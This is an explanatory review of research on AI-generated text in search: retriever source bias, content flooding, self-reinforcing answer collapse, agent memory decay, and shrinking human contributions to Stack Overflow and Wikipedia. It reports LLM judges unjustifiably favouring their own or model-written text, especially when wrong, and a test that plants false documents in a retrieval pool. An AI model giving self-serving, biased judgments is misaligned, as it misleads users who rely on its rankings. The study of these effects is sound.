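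The gap is much smaller when the score covers the top five results, which suggests that the two versions often rank close together. The bias therefore matters most to someone who reads only the first result. A chatbot that reads ten passages will often get both versions. Choosing a faithful rewrite over its original also does not reduce accuracy.

### Is predictable text the cause?

Dai and colleagues suggested that dense retrievers match AI text more easily because it is more predictable. It has lower perplexity than human text, and dense retrievers are built from language models. The rewrites also seemed to stay closer to their main topics, with less incidental detail, which could make them look like more direct answers.

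Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested the first idea by having Llama 2 rewrite texts at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable, and ANCE gave them higher scores. They then used a regression to separate the effect of predictability from that of meaning. The effect of predictability was statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, but in only one of the six that used scientific papers. They call it "relatively weak", though even a small bonus can decide the order of two nearly identical texts. Their method also assumes that predictability is the only difference between an AI version and its original that could affect the score, which is doubtful because the two also differ in length and word choice.

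Later tests found very little support for predictability as the main cause. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured how predictable each text was to the retriever's own encoder. The more predictable of the two versions scored higher in only about half of the pairs, as it would by chance. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, compared perplexity with retrieval scores for about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. The correlations were between −0.02 and −0.03, so differences in perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

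### What retrievers learn from their training examples

The four dense retrievers in Dai's test also shared a training set, MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl therefore tested Contriever before and after that training. Beforehand, it ranked a relevant human-written version first for 27.7% of SciFact queries and an AI-written version first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

Contriever's preference changed with its training data. When the researchers trained it on the human passages in NQ320K, it favoured human text on that collection by 41.7% to 14.6%. When they trained it on AI rewrites of those passages, it favoured AI text by 36.7% to 22.1%. Developers who train future retrievers on web pages without checking who wrote them could therefore unintentionally strengthen the bias towards AI text.

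Huang, Bi and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers whose training relied on relevance labels like those in MS MARCO favoured AI text on every dataset, and 61 of the 70 differences were statistically significant. The other eight, which included general-purpose models of the sort many RAG systems use, gave mixed results. One of them, BCE, favoured human text on 12 datasets. The AI passages were often shorter than the originals, but lengthening them did not reverse the bias in the first five retrievers.

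The likely reason is that the passages people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are, on average, more predictable than the rest and use slightly rarer words. A retriever can therefore learn to treat this polished style as a sign of relevance, and AI text differs from human text in the same two ways. If this is right, retrievers favour the style rather than AI authorship itself, so they should also favour fluent human writing.

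To test this explanation, the team changed the passages that a retriever learns to score lower. Under standard training, AI text led human text by about 10 percentage points in the top five results, with higher places counting for more. The lead shrank to about 2 points when all of these passages were ones that people had marked as relevant to other questions, and so were equally polished, but the retriever also became somewhat worse at finding relevant documents. Another fix, which needs no retraining, removes the part of the list of numbers representing each document that tends to separate AI text from human text. This reduced the bias by between a third and nine-tenths, depending on the retriever. The researchers consider training labels a plausible cause of source bias, but not necessarily the only one.

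### Keyword search follows the wording of the query

Word choice explains why BM25 favours human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that LLMs often replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically". A search for "important" will therefore match more human pages. The team had an LLM rewrite eight datasets, and BM25 favoured human text on all of them when people wrote the queries. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, the preference weakened on all eight datasets and was close to zero on seven. This matters for chatbots because they often write their own search queries.

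Huang, Chen and colleagues also criticise the usual way of measuring source bias, which counts only documents labelled as relevant. In their example, human pages take six of the top ten places, including the first two, but AI pages get the higher score because nobody has labelled those first two. Incomplete labels may therefore explain part of the bias in some earlier results. They can't explain all of it, because the 2026 test of 13 retrievers counted every document in the top five and still found the bias in retrievers with MS MARCO-style training.

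### Do models favour their own writing?

Some search systems use an LLM to rank results, and in a chatbot an LLM decides which of the retrieved pages to use. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then chose the better summary from pairs. Suppose GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If both models judged only quality, and judged it alike, GPT-3.5 would pick its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two shares added up to more than 100%, which is evidence that at least one of the two was biased. All three models favoured their own work most strongly when the alternative was a human summary.

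GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, and models trained to better recognise their own text came to favour it more. But swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the Llama 2 results are very weak evidence.

A model may also favour its own text because the text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of the preference in capable models. The unjustified preference appeared mainly where a model had got the answer wrong, and it was larger in stronger models, although they made fewer such mistakes. A model that retrieved one of its own earlier errors could therefore favour it over a correct source.

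*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined results from an earlier study of "AI–AI bias" and found that models shared a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If this is right, using one company's model to rank text from another company's model would not remove the bias.

Other experiments found no such preference. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an LLM graded how relevant MS MARCO documents were to a query, and AI rewrites received slightly more low grades than the originals. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that three LLMs could even lean towards citing sources with human authors when told who had written each one. The task probably makes a difference, since choosing the better of two summaries involves judging style much more than deciding whether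 a page answers a question does.

### What happens when AI articles flood the results

Yu and colleagues at the search company Naver gradually added AI text to a pool of documents. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and used Google to find ten web documents for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model that a content farm might choose, write 20 articles per question. The model based each article on a random selection of the ten documents and included their distinctive keywords, as a marketer would.

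In each of 20 rounds, the team added one AI article per question. BM25 or an LLM ranked the documents, and a separate LLM answered each question from the top ten. A more capable model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers against MS MARCO's reference answers.

| Round | AI share of pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, LLM ranker | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Answer accuracy, LLM ranker |
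|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

After five rounds, each question had five AI articles, so they could fill at most half of the top ten. They filled 43–45% of it, so nearly all of them made the top ten. By the last round, AI articles made up 87% of the documents the answers cited under BM25 and 82% under the LLM ranker.

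In Yu's experiment, BM25 favoured the AI articles, although it had favoured human text in Dai's test. The keywords probably explain much of the difference. The AI articles also combined several pages on the question, whereas each of Dai's rewrites had to match a single original. Yu's experiment therefore measures the advantage of text written to rank well, and source bias in the strict sense may be only a small part of that advantage.

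A simple formula connects the AI share of an archive with the exposure share. If p is the share of AI documents in the pool, and each is a times as likely as a human document to reach the results, then

exposure share = a × p / (a × p + 1 − p)

Let a be the odds that a search result contains AI text, divided by the odds that a document in the pool does. In Yu's experiment, when half the pool was AI text, a was about 2.1 for BM25 and 3.2 for the LLM ranker. By the end, it was about 2 for both. About 24% of web pages contain AI text, so if a were 2 across the whole web, about 39% of search results would contain it.

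Answer accuracy stayed at roughly 68–71% because the AI articles were correct more often than the pages they displaced. The judge model rated 67% of the AI articles correct, compared with 52% of the original documents. An article that merges several pages is probably more likely to include the right answer than any one of them. If the ranking had ignored correctness, filling 80% of the top ten with AI articles would have raised the share of correct documents there from 52% to about 64%. Answers hardly improved, perhaps because the AI articles repeated information from the same ten originals that the answering model had read at the start.

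In a second scenario, the team instead added deliberately false documents. These made up between 14% and 24% of BM25's top ten results in the rounds reported, but almost none reached the LLM ranker's top ten. The largest fall in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, with BM25 in the final round. Even that may be partly noise, because accuracy with the LLM ranker varied between 66.6% and 69.0% although the answering model read almost only original pages throughout.

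The AI articles in the first scenario always drew on the original web pages, so errors couldn't build up from one AI text to the next. The result therefore shows that accuracy can hold up when AI text summarises human sources well, but not what would happen if those sources were missing or the writers relied on a model's memory.

### How much AI text live search shows

For more than a year, about half of new online articles have been mainly AI-written, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), citing figures from the marketing firm Graphite. But an earlier Graphite study found that such articles made up only 14% of those ranking in Google Search (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). Graphite had put that share at 12% in May 2024, when human articles also tended to rank above AI ones. In Graphite's own test, its detector wrongly flagged 4.2%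 of human articles as AI-written. If that error rate held for the ranked articles, the true share would be closer to 10%.

Most of the laboratory tests suggest the opposite, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so AI text would be rarer there than among new articles even if Google treated AI and human writing alike. Graphite suspects that the growth in AI articles stopped because publishers found that they did poorly in search.

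Google also considers more than how well a page's text matches the query. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results for 11,500 queries with those of Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI summaries shown above the ordinary results. The ordinary results came more often from popular sites and from government and educational institutions. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text is rarer on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites, just as it is rarer on well-linked sites. Ranking by reputation could therefore keep AI text out of the top results even if text matching favours it.

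The sources that AI search tools cite overlap little with ordinary search results. In the Google comparison, the overlap averaged below 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of ten sources that share three would score 0.18. Evidence about Google's ordinary results is therefore a poor guide to which sources chatbots use.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real people about politics, health and the environment. The detector Pangram labelled about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share for environmental questions. Druck and Smith's figure of 42.7% for ChatGPT also includes partly AI-written pages and comes mostly from questions that attract marketers. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the whole web, 24%, falls between the two. Neither chatbot study compared the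 cited pages with other relevant pages that the chatbots could have used, so neither can show whether the chatbots' retrievers had a source bias.

A chatbot can also cite more AI text because it has access to fewer human pages. Google's AI Overviews were less likely to use sites that block the company's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI products, even though Google had access to their content. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do. A retriever with no preference for AI text could therefore still show more of it, because some of the best human reporting would be missing from the pages it ranks.

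## Do answers get worse when an AI keeps retrieving earlier AI answers?

In Yu's experiment, answers stayed accurate while AI articles filled the search results, but all of those articles drew on original web pages. Other researchers have added a model's answers to the archive so that its later answers can draw on them. On factual questions, the search results got worse over ten rounds, while the answers stayed about as accurate as before. On questions of opinion and advice, the answers became nearly identical, but the researchers did not measure whether they became less accurate. Accuracy falls most clearly when AI agents store their own work and reuse it without checking it.

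### Worse search results, equally accurate answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, took 200 questions from each of four standard factual question sets (NQ, WebQ, TriviaQA and PopQA). Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, wrote a 100-word background text on each question from memory, and the researchers added these texts to a collection of human-written documents. In each round, a retriever picked five documents per question, each model wrote a new text from them and its own knowledge, and the researchers added the new texts to the collection. They ran ten rounds with each of ten retrieval systems. All five models are now long out of date, so the experiment is mainly useful for the mechanism it showed.

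Retrieval accuracy here was the share of questions for which at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer. Answer accuracy was the share of the models' texts that contained the correct answer. Both measures relied on matching words, so a text that mentioned the correct answer only to reject it would count as correct.

Adding the first AI texts mostly improved retrieval accuracy. With the keyword retriever BM25, it rose from 62.5% to 82.0% on TriviaQA, although some dense retrievers did slightly worse than before on NQ and PopQA. Retrieval accuracy then fell by an average of 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA from the first round to the last. Answer accuracy fluctuated slightly but stayed about the same.

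By the tenth round, human-written documents made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on all four question sets. The design made this likely, because nobody added new human documents and each question had gained about 50 AI texts, enough to fill the top 50.

### How questions became fixed as right or wrong

Correct documents disappeared from the results mainly for questions that the models were already getting wrong. At first, the top five results for these questions often included a correct document that the model had failed to use. Then the models' wrong answers entered the collection, ranked highly and pushed the correct document down. When a model was right, its new texts repeated the right answer, but this could not raise retrieval accuracy much because one correct document in the top five already counted as a success.

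By round ten, the top five results almost always contained the right answer when the model answered correctly, and almost never did when it answered wrongly. In each of the later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

An invented example shows how retrieval accuracy can fall without lowering answer accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly, and the top five retrieved documents include a correct one for each of those 100. They also include a correct one for 40 of the 100 questions it gets wrong. Retrieval accuracy is therefore 140 out of 200, or 70%. If AI texts push out the correct documents for 30 of those 40 questions, retrieval accuracy falls to 55%, a drop of about a fifth, much like the one on NQ. Answer accuracy stays at 50% because the model wasn't using those documents.

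But a person looking through the results, or a better model, might have used them. So although answer accuracy has remained steady, wrong answers have become harder for anyone to detect.

Answers can still become more accurate as retrieval gets worse, if the models improve. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues replaced the models with stronger ones as the rounds went on, starting with a model of half a billion parameters and ending with GPT-3.5 and others. On NQ, the share of questions with a correct document in the top 20 fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, but answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%. On WebQ, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 44.2%. No comparison run had the strongest models read only the original documents, so we can't tell how much the AI texts lowered their accuracy.

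The loop did little to correct planted errors. When the first AI texts all argued for the same wrong answer to a question, wrong answers outnumbered right ones on NQ and PopQA. Right answers became only slightly more common over the following rounds.

Filtering out AI text with a detector kept more than 30% of the top five results on NQ human-written after ten rounds, but answer accuracy fell on all four question sets, and by over 14% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector also removed useful human documents. The AI texts may have been useful too, since they had improved retrieval most on TriviaQA. A filter that replaced near-duplicates, whoever wrote them, maintained or improved accuracy but preserved few human documents.

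### Answers that become nearly identical

Druck and Smith used much newer models and measured answer diversity instead of accuracy. They started with web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model answered each question ten times using that question's sources. It then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. Such an article is a self-authored reference, meaning a document that a model wrote from its own earlier answer and later retrieves.

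The experiment had three designs. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 questions that compare named things, such as restaurants or products. A run counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things.

| Design | What happens in each round | Rounds | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New self-authored articles replace every source | 10 | 3% | 88% |
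| Replace One | One self-authored article replaces one original source | 20 | 3% | 88% |
| Search | One self-authored article joins a pool, and a retriever picks ten passages from the pool | 30 | 2% | 77% |

For advice questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, a run counted as collapsed if GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it compared to be essentially the same. Across all designs, models and questions, 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%) collapsed. On comparison questions, collapse also occurred in 80% of runs with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 92% of runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In control runs without articles the model had written itself, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would explain.

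After one self-authored article had replaced one original source, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed. The figure was not much higher, at 28.7%, when the researchers replaced all the sources at once.

Which answer survived depended partly on chance. When Druck and Smith ran their question about the best Twitch streamers nine times, the runs ended with different lists. In a run on the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers and in none of the last. Across the comparison questions, even items named in every first answer dropped out about 7–10% of the time.

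These results don't measure how accurate the answers were. A run that ended with ten copies of the same restaurant list counted as collapsed whether the list was excellent or bad. Druck and Smith also left out questions with one correct answer, reasoning that answers to those should agree from the start. That is reasonable for a study of diversity, but those questions would have made it easiest to check whether the loop spreads errors.

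The runs were also harsher than the web in that nobody else published anything during them. Two of the designs assumed that a retriever would find the model's articles. The Search design did not make this assumption, and more than 70% of its runs still collapsed, but it too started from a small pool of pages. Druck and Smith say they have not shown that this collapse is already happening.

The researchers work for Graphite, which advises companies on visibility in AI search and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But they published their raw data and rejected several set-ups that would have produced faster collapse.

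### Why a single article has so much influence

In the second round of Replace One, models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time when those articles were among their sources. They cited original pages far less often, and it made little difference whether AI or humans had written them (9.4% for AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones).

The self-authored articles might have been cited more often simply because they were better sources. GPT-5.2 rated them as more direct, more relevant and better organised than the original pages, though no more accurate. When Druck and Smith compared only sources with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the gap narrowed to a citation rate of 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for the others.

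Models may prefer their own style, as Panickssery and colleagues found with summaries. But the same model also drew the article's conclusion from mostly the same pages, so it is likely to agree with that conclusion on a second reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but giving the model an article in its own style that argues for a different answer could.

If agreement is the main reason, the model is in effect counting its first answer twice. That answer was one random pick among many possible ones, but once it is in the sources, it looks like outside support for the same answer.

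### Different models can drift together

Different models can also become more alike when they read one another's output. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral share a pool of text. The pool started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, a mix of positive, negative and neutral. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the pool and answered a question about Bitcoin's prospects in one sentence. One answer from each model then joined the pool, and by the end about nine-tenths of the posts were AI-written.

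The researchers measured how far apart in meaning the three models' average answers were. The overall distance fell from more than 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers to the question also became more alike.

The answers lost detail over successive rounds. In the first round, the answer from Meta's Llama included a price of about $30,000 and an upcoming interest rate announcement, while the answer from DeepSeek's model mentioned PayPal, JPMorgan and Tesla. By round 60, Llama's answer consisted of generalities such as "growing mainstream adoption, institutional integration", and the answer from DeepSeek's model also predicted mainstream adoption.

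A simplified mathematical version explains the convergence. Each model is now a weighted mix of fixed bell curves. In each round it reads k points from the shared pool, and after each point it moves a fraction 1/k of the way towards what that point suggests. Two models with different weights draw from the same pool, so reading pulls both towards the same place. After k points, the expected difference between their weights is roughly

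(1 − 1/k)^k ≈ 0.37

of what it was, at least when k is large. After five rounds, less than 1% of the original difference would remain. The calculation works the same way whether the pool is accurate or not, and Wang and colleagues stress that convergence is neither good nor bad in itself. Their experiment with real models covered one question and used random reading instead of ranked search, so it can't tell us how fast models on the web might converge.

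### How lost diversity can cost accuracy

Copying makes a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three independent sources are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three are copies of one source, the majority is right 80% of the time.

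A single copy removes the whole gain. If the second source copies the first, those two always outvote the third, and the majority is again right 80% of the time.

Agreement also becomes less informative. Three independent sources all agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time. In the other 48%, the reader can see the disagreement and knows to look further. Three copies of one source always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident and will never see a disagreement that prompts them to check.

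An AI summary can still be more accurate than its sources, as in Yu's experiment. A model that reads three independent sources and correctly reports the majority view will be right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one of them. A problem arises when a later reader finds three such summaries of the same three sources and counts them as separate evidence. The majority view among those summaries is still right only 89.6% of the time, whereas the majority view among nine independent sources would be right 98% of the time.

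Nobody has directly measured this loss of accuracy in a loop like Druck and Smith's. In Chen's experiment, which did use factual questions, answer accuracy held steady even as the search results became more alike, probably because the models were not very good at using a lone correct document when they had one. A model that weighs its sources more carefully could lose more accuracy when they all derive from a single answer.

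### What one rewrite can remove

Models also rewrite existing pages, and a rewrite can drop facts that a later answer needs. To test this, Huang and colleagues had models revise articles published from 2020 to 2024 on Wikinews, Wikipedia's sister news site, with only the instruction "Revise the following news". GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,857 multiple-choice questions from the original articles, and another model answered them using either three retrieved passages or the whole article.

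The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these questions, pooled over the five years. Without any article, it scored 74.9%.

| Version of the articles | Three retrieved passages | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o-mini's rewrites made almost no difference to accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash's rewrites lowered it by about five percentage points when the answering model used retrieval and by about eight when it had the whole article. Since the loss was at least as large with the whole article, the main problem was missing or vague information rather than a failure to find the right passage. Rewrites by the newer Gemini model lowered accuracy less.

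A rewrite can lead to a wrong answer by omitting or merging details, even if it contains no false statement. In one original article, a pallet of old batteries left the International Space Station on 11 March 2021. The rewrite gave only "March 2021", and the answering model answered 8 March. Another rewrite merged a statement by France's president with one from the United Kingdom, which could lead a model to name the wrong country.

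The choice of retriever sometimes affected accuracy more than the rewriting did. DeepSeek-V3 answered 86.1% of the questions correctly without any articles, but only 77.5% when given three passages from the original, human-written articles. The retriever used BERT, an old general-purpose language model, and DeepSeek-V3 was instructed to answer from the retrieved passages. Irrelevant passages probably caused it to miss questions it could answer correctly without them.

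Huang and colleagues tested a single rewrite, so their figures don't show what happens when models rewrite a page repeatedly. Later rewrites could remove more details, and a model could not reliably restore the 11 March date unless it had already learned the date or went back to the original article.

### Agents that reuse their own work

Many AI agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and consult it for new ones. This memory is like a small archive that a single model both writes and reads. Researchers can grade each task to see whether reusing the memory makes the agent more or less accurate.

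Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and their stored solutions. Each memory started with 100 or 180 examples, and the researchers compared four rules for adding more.

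| What the agent adds to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All of its own work | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that an LLM approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents clearly worse than storing nothing new. The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent copied the old solution, including any mistakes. The copied mistake then went into memory as another example. With a strict check on what was stored, the same copying spread correct solutions, and the driving agent kept improving as its memory grew.

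An LLM's approval was an unreliable substitute for checking against the right answer. Relying on it nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but the driving agent still did worse than with no additions. The strict check required answers that the researchers already had but an archive's editors often lack.

Agents can also damage their memory by rewriting it. Many condense their records into general lessons and revise these as they go, rather than keeping the full records. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without a memory. The model then wrote lessons from the puzzles and revised them after each one, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still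 solved every one, so the damage seems to have come from repeated piecemeal revision.

In a longer test, the agents managed their own memories for 400 steps. They improved at first and then declined.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

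Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with a memory than without one, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up doing worse. Zhang and colleagues found that models grouped puzzles that only looked similar and left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. Agents that could keep the full records did about twice as well as agents that had to condense everything.

Deleting a faulty rule from an AI agent's memory may not get rid of it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that follows such a rule leaves records of what it did. If the agent later draws lessons from those records, it can arrive at the same rule again. The wrong year for the Casio watch survived in a similar way, through the BBC article that had copied it.

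To limit this, they had agents write guidance for each task from stored records and then discard it. They tested three open models on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simple science experiments. After ten rounds, agents that discarded their guidance succeeded in 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that reused only the raw records and 49.0% for those that reused only stored rules. In a direct test with one model, Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance instead of discarding it cut success on the household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%. The evidence that old errors caused the new ones is weaker, since it rests on associations between earlier and later rules.

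Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. A simple agent without memory succeeded in about 41% of the tasks, and even the agents that relied on stored rules did better on average. Agents benefited from their own past work, even with its mistakes, but they lost part of that benefit by storing their conclusions and reusing them in later tasks.

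## Can human contribution and checking keep pace?

AI agents kept better memories when entries had to pass a strict check. In public archives, people do much of that checking, and they also add facts that no model has learned yet. Programmers now ask very few questions on Stack Overflow, their largest public question-and-answer site, and chatbots are a major cause. Wikipedia has lost readers, but AI has had little visible effect on how much people edit it. Theoretical work suggests that moderate AI use can reduce errors as long as people check what they copy, but that easy access to AI answers could leave people with less reason to learn things that others rely on.

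### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

A programmer who gets stuck can post the problem on Stack Overflow. Other programmers answer it and vote on the answers, and anyone who later has the same problem can read them. AI developers have also trained models on these posts.

Contributions to Stack Overflow were falling long before ChatGPT. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports that the site received about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the weekly number had fallen to about 40,000. At the earlier pace, a drop that large would have taken nearly three years.

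To estimate how much of this ChatGPT caused, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that it should have affected less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not easily get ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was still poor. They estimated that posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites after six months, and by 15% on average over the whole period. A relative fall of 25% would occur, for example, if posts fell by a third on Stack Overflow and by a ninth on the other sites, because 1 − 0.67/0.89 is about 0.25. They consider 25% a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

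This is good evidence for those six months because the five sites had moved in similar ways during most of 2022. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research by Burtch and colleagues in which questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release, but there was no effect on Reddit, a more general discussion site. This suggests that people hadn't simply lost interest in online forums.

The numbers have since fallen much further. Stack Overflow received more than 200,000 questions a month in early 2014 and only 3,862 in December 2025, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. The December figure was 78% lower than a year before. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the latest count, which is fewer than 50 questions a day. (PPC Land also writes that the monthly number had fallen thirtyfold since January, but compared with Techzine's December count it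 fell by 63%.)

It is harder to say how much of this later fall AI caused. Chatbots have become good at mathematics and China now has its own, so the four comparison sites are no longer very useful. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the trend in questions about 30 programming languages over the two years before ChatGPT and extends it forward. By November 2025, the number of questions was about 80% below that trend.

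Extending a trend for three years is risky, especially since Stack Overflow's decline had already sped up once before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates that change to June 2020. It also notes that ChatGPT is polite and answers every question, unlike the site's moderators. AI probably caused most of the fall since 2022, but a friendlier site might have kept more of its users.

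Programmers still solve their problems, but many of the solutions now stay in private chatbot conversations. The company that runs the chatbot may learn from them, but its competitors and the public can't. *Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, where developers' output has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and discussions.

### Were the lost questions worth keeping?

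Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as easy or duplicate questions. Losing only the easy or duplicate ones would have done little harm, since the archive already held answers to most of them. But in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, beginners and experts alike posted less, and posts received about as many votes for and against as before. Votes are only a rough measure of value, though, because a very basic question can earn many if thousands of people have the same problem.

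Over three years, easy questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues had an LLM grade 54,600 questions about the Python language as basic, intermediate or advanced. The table combines these grades with the 80% fall to show roughly what happened to every 100 questions that the earlier trend predicted. (The published shares don't add up to exactly 100%.)

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share in late 2025 | Questions expected | Questions asked |
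|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 33 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 53 | 7 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 15 | 11 |

Advanced questions more than tripled as a share of the total, but their number still fell by about a quarter. The real loss may be larger, because the 80% drop in total questions covers all 30 languages, and the most widely used ones, such as Python, tended to lose more.

The grades are uncertain. Four people graded 324 questions by hand and all agreed on only 124, and the team tested the LLM on those clear cases. A more mechanical measure, the number of branches and loops in posted code, rose only 4.9% above its earlier trend. The shift towards harder questions is probably real but could be smaller than it appears in the table.

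Han and colleagues also report that easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which models had more text to learn from, but the evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the fall in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points a week on popular topics and by 0.11 on rare ones. The second figure was not statistically significant, but rare topics have so few questions that even a real change would be hard to detect.

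New subjects matter most for later answers, because neither the archive nor a model's training data covers them yet. People still ask about some of them on Stack Overflow. For example, the share of Python questions about OpenAI's API rose from 0.008% to 0.15%. But the site gets fewer than 50 questions a day on all subjects, so a chatbot that searches for help with a newly released library will often find no human discussion there.

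### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia is losing readers much more slowly. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* (2025) explains that the Foundation first had to improve its bot detection because some bots had passed for people. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion bot views in 2025, compared with an average of about 185 billion human views a year over the past decade. With that many bot views, a small change in how many go undetected could noticeably shift the estimate of human views.

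Wikipedia's page views were also weak before chatbots became popular. Henner (2026) reports in *Wikipedia at 25* that they have fallen by 9% since 2016, while the internet grew by 83%. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles on important subjects in eight languages and found that their views fell by 26% between 2016–2019 and the year to March 2026.

The losses depended heavily on the subject. Articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while those on people and places lost less than 10% in half of the languages. Chatbots could account for this pattern, since they are good at explaining theorems and chemical reactions. But views of English articles fell only 15%, the smallest drop among the eight languages, even though many English speakers use chatbots. Villa suspects that LLMs are the biggest cause and also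 mentions social media, apps and changes to Google's search.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) isolates the effect of chatbots better by comparing articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on a subject with articles that don't. After ChatGPT's launch, the similar articles lost views relative to the others. They may also have received fewer edits, especially the new ones, but that result was inconclusive.

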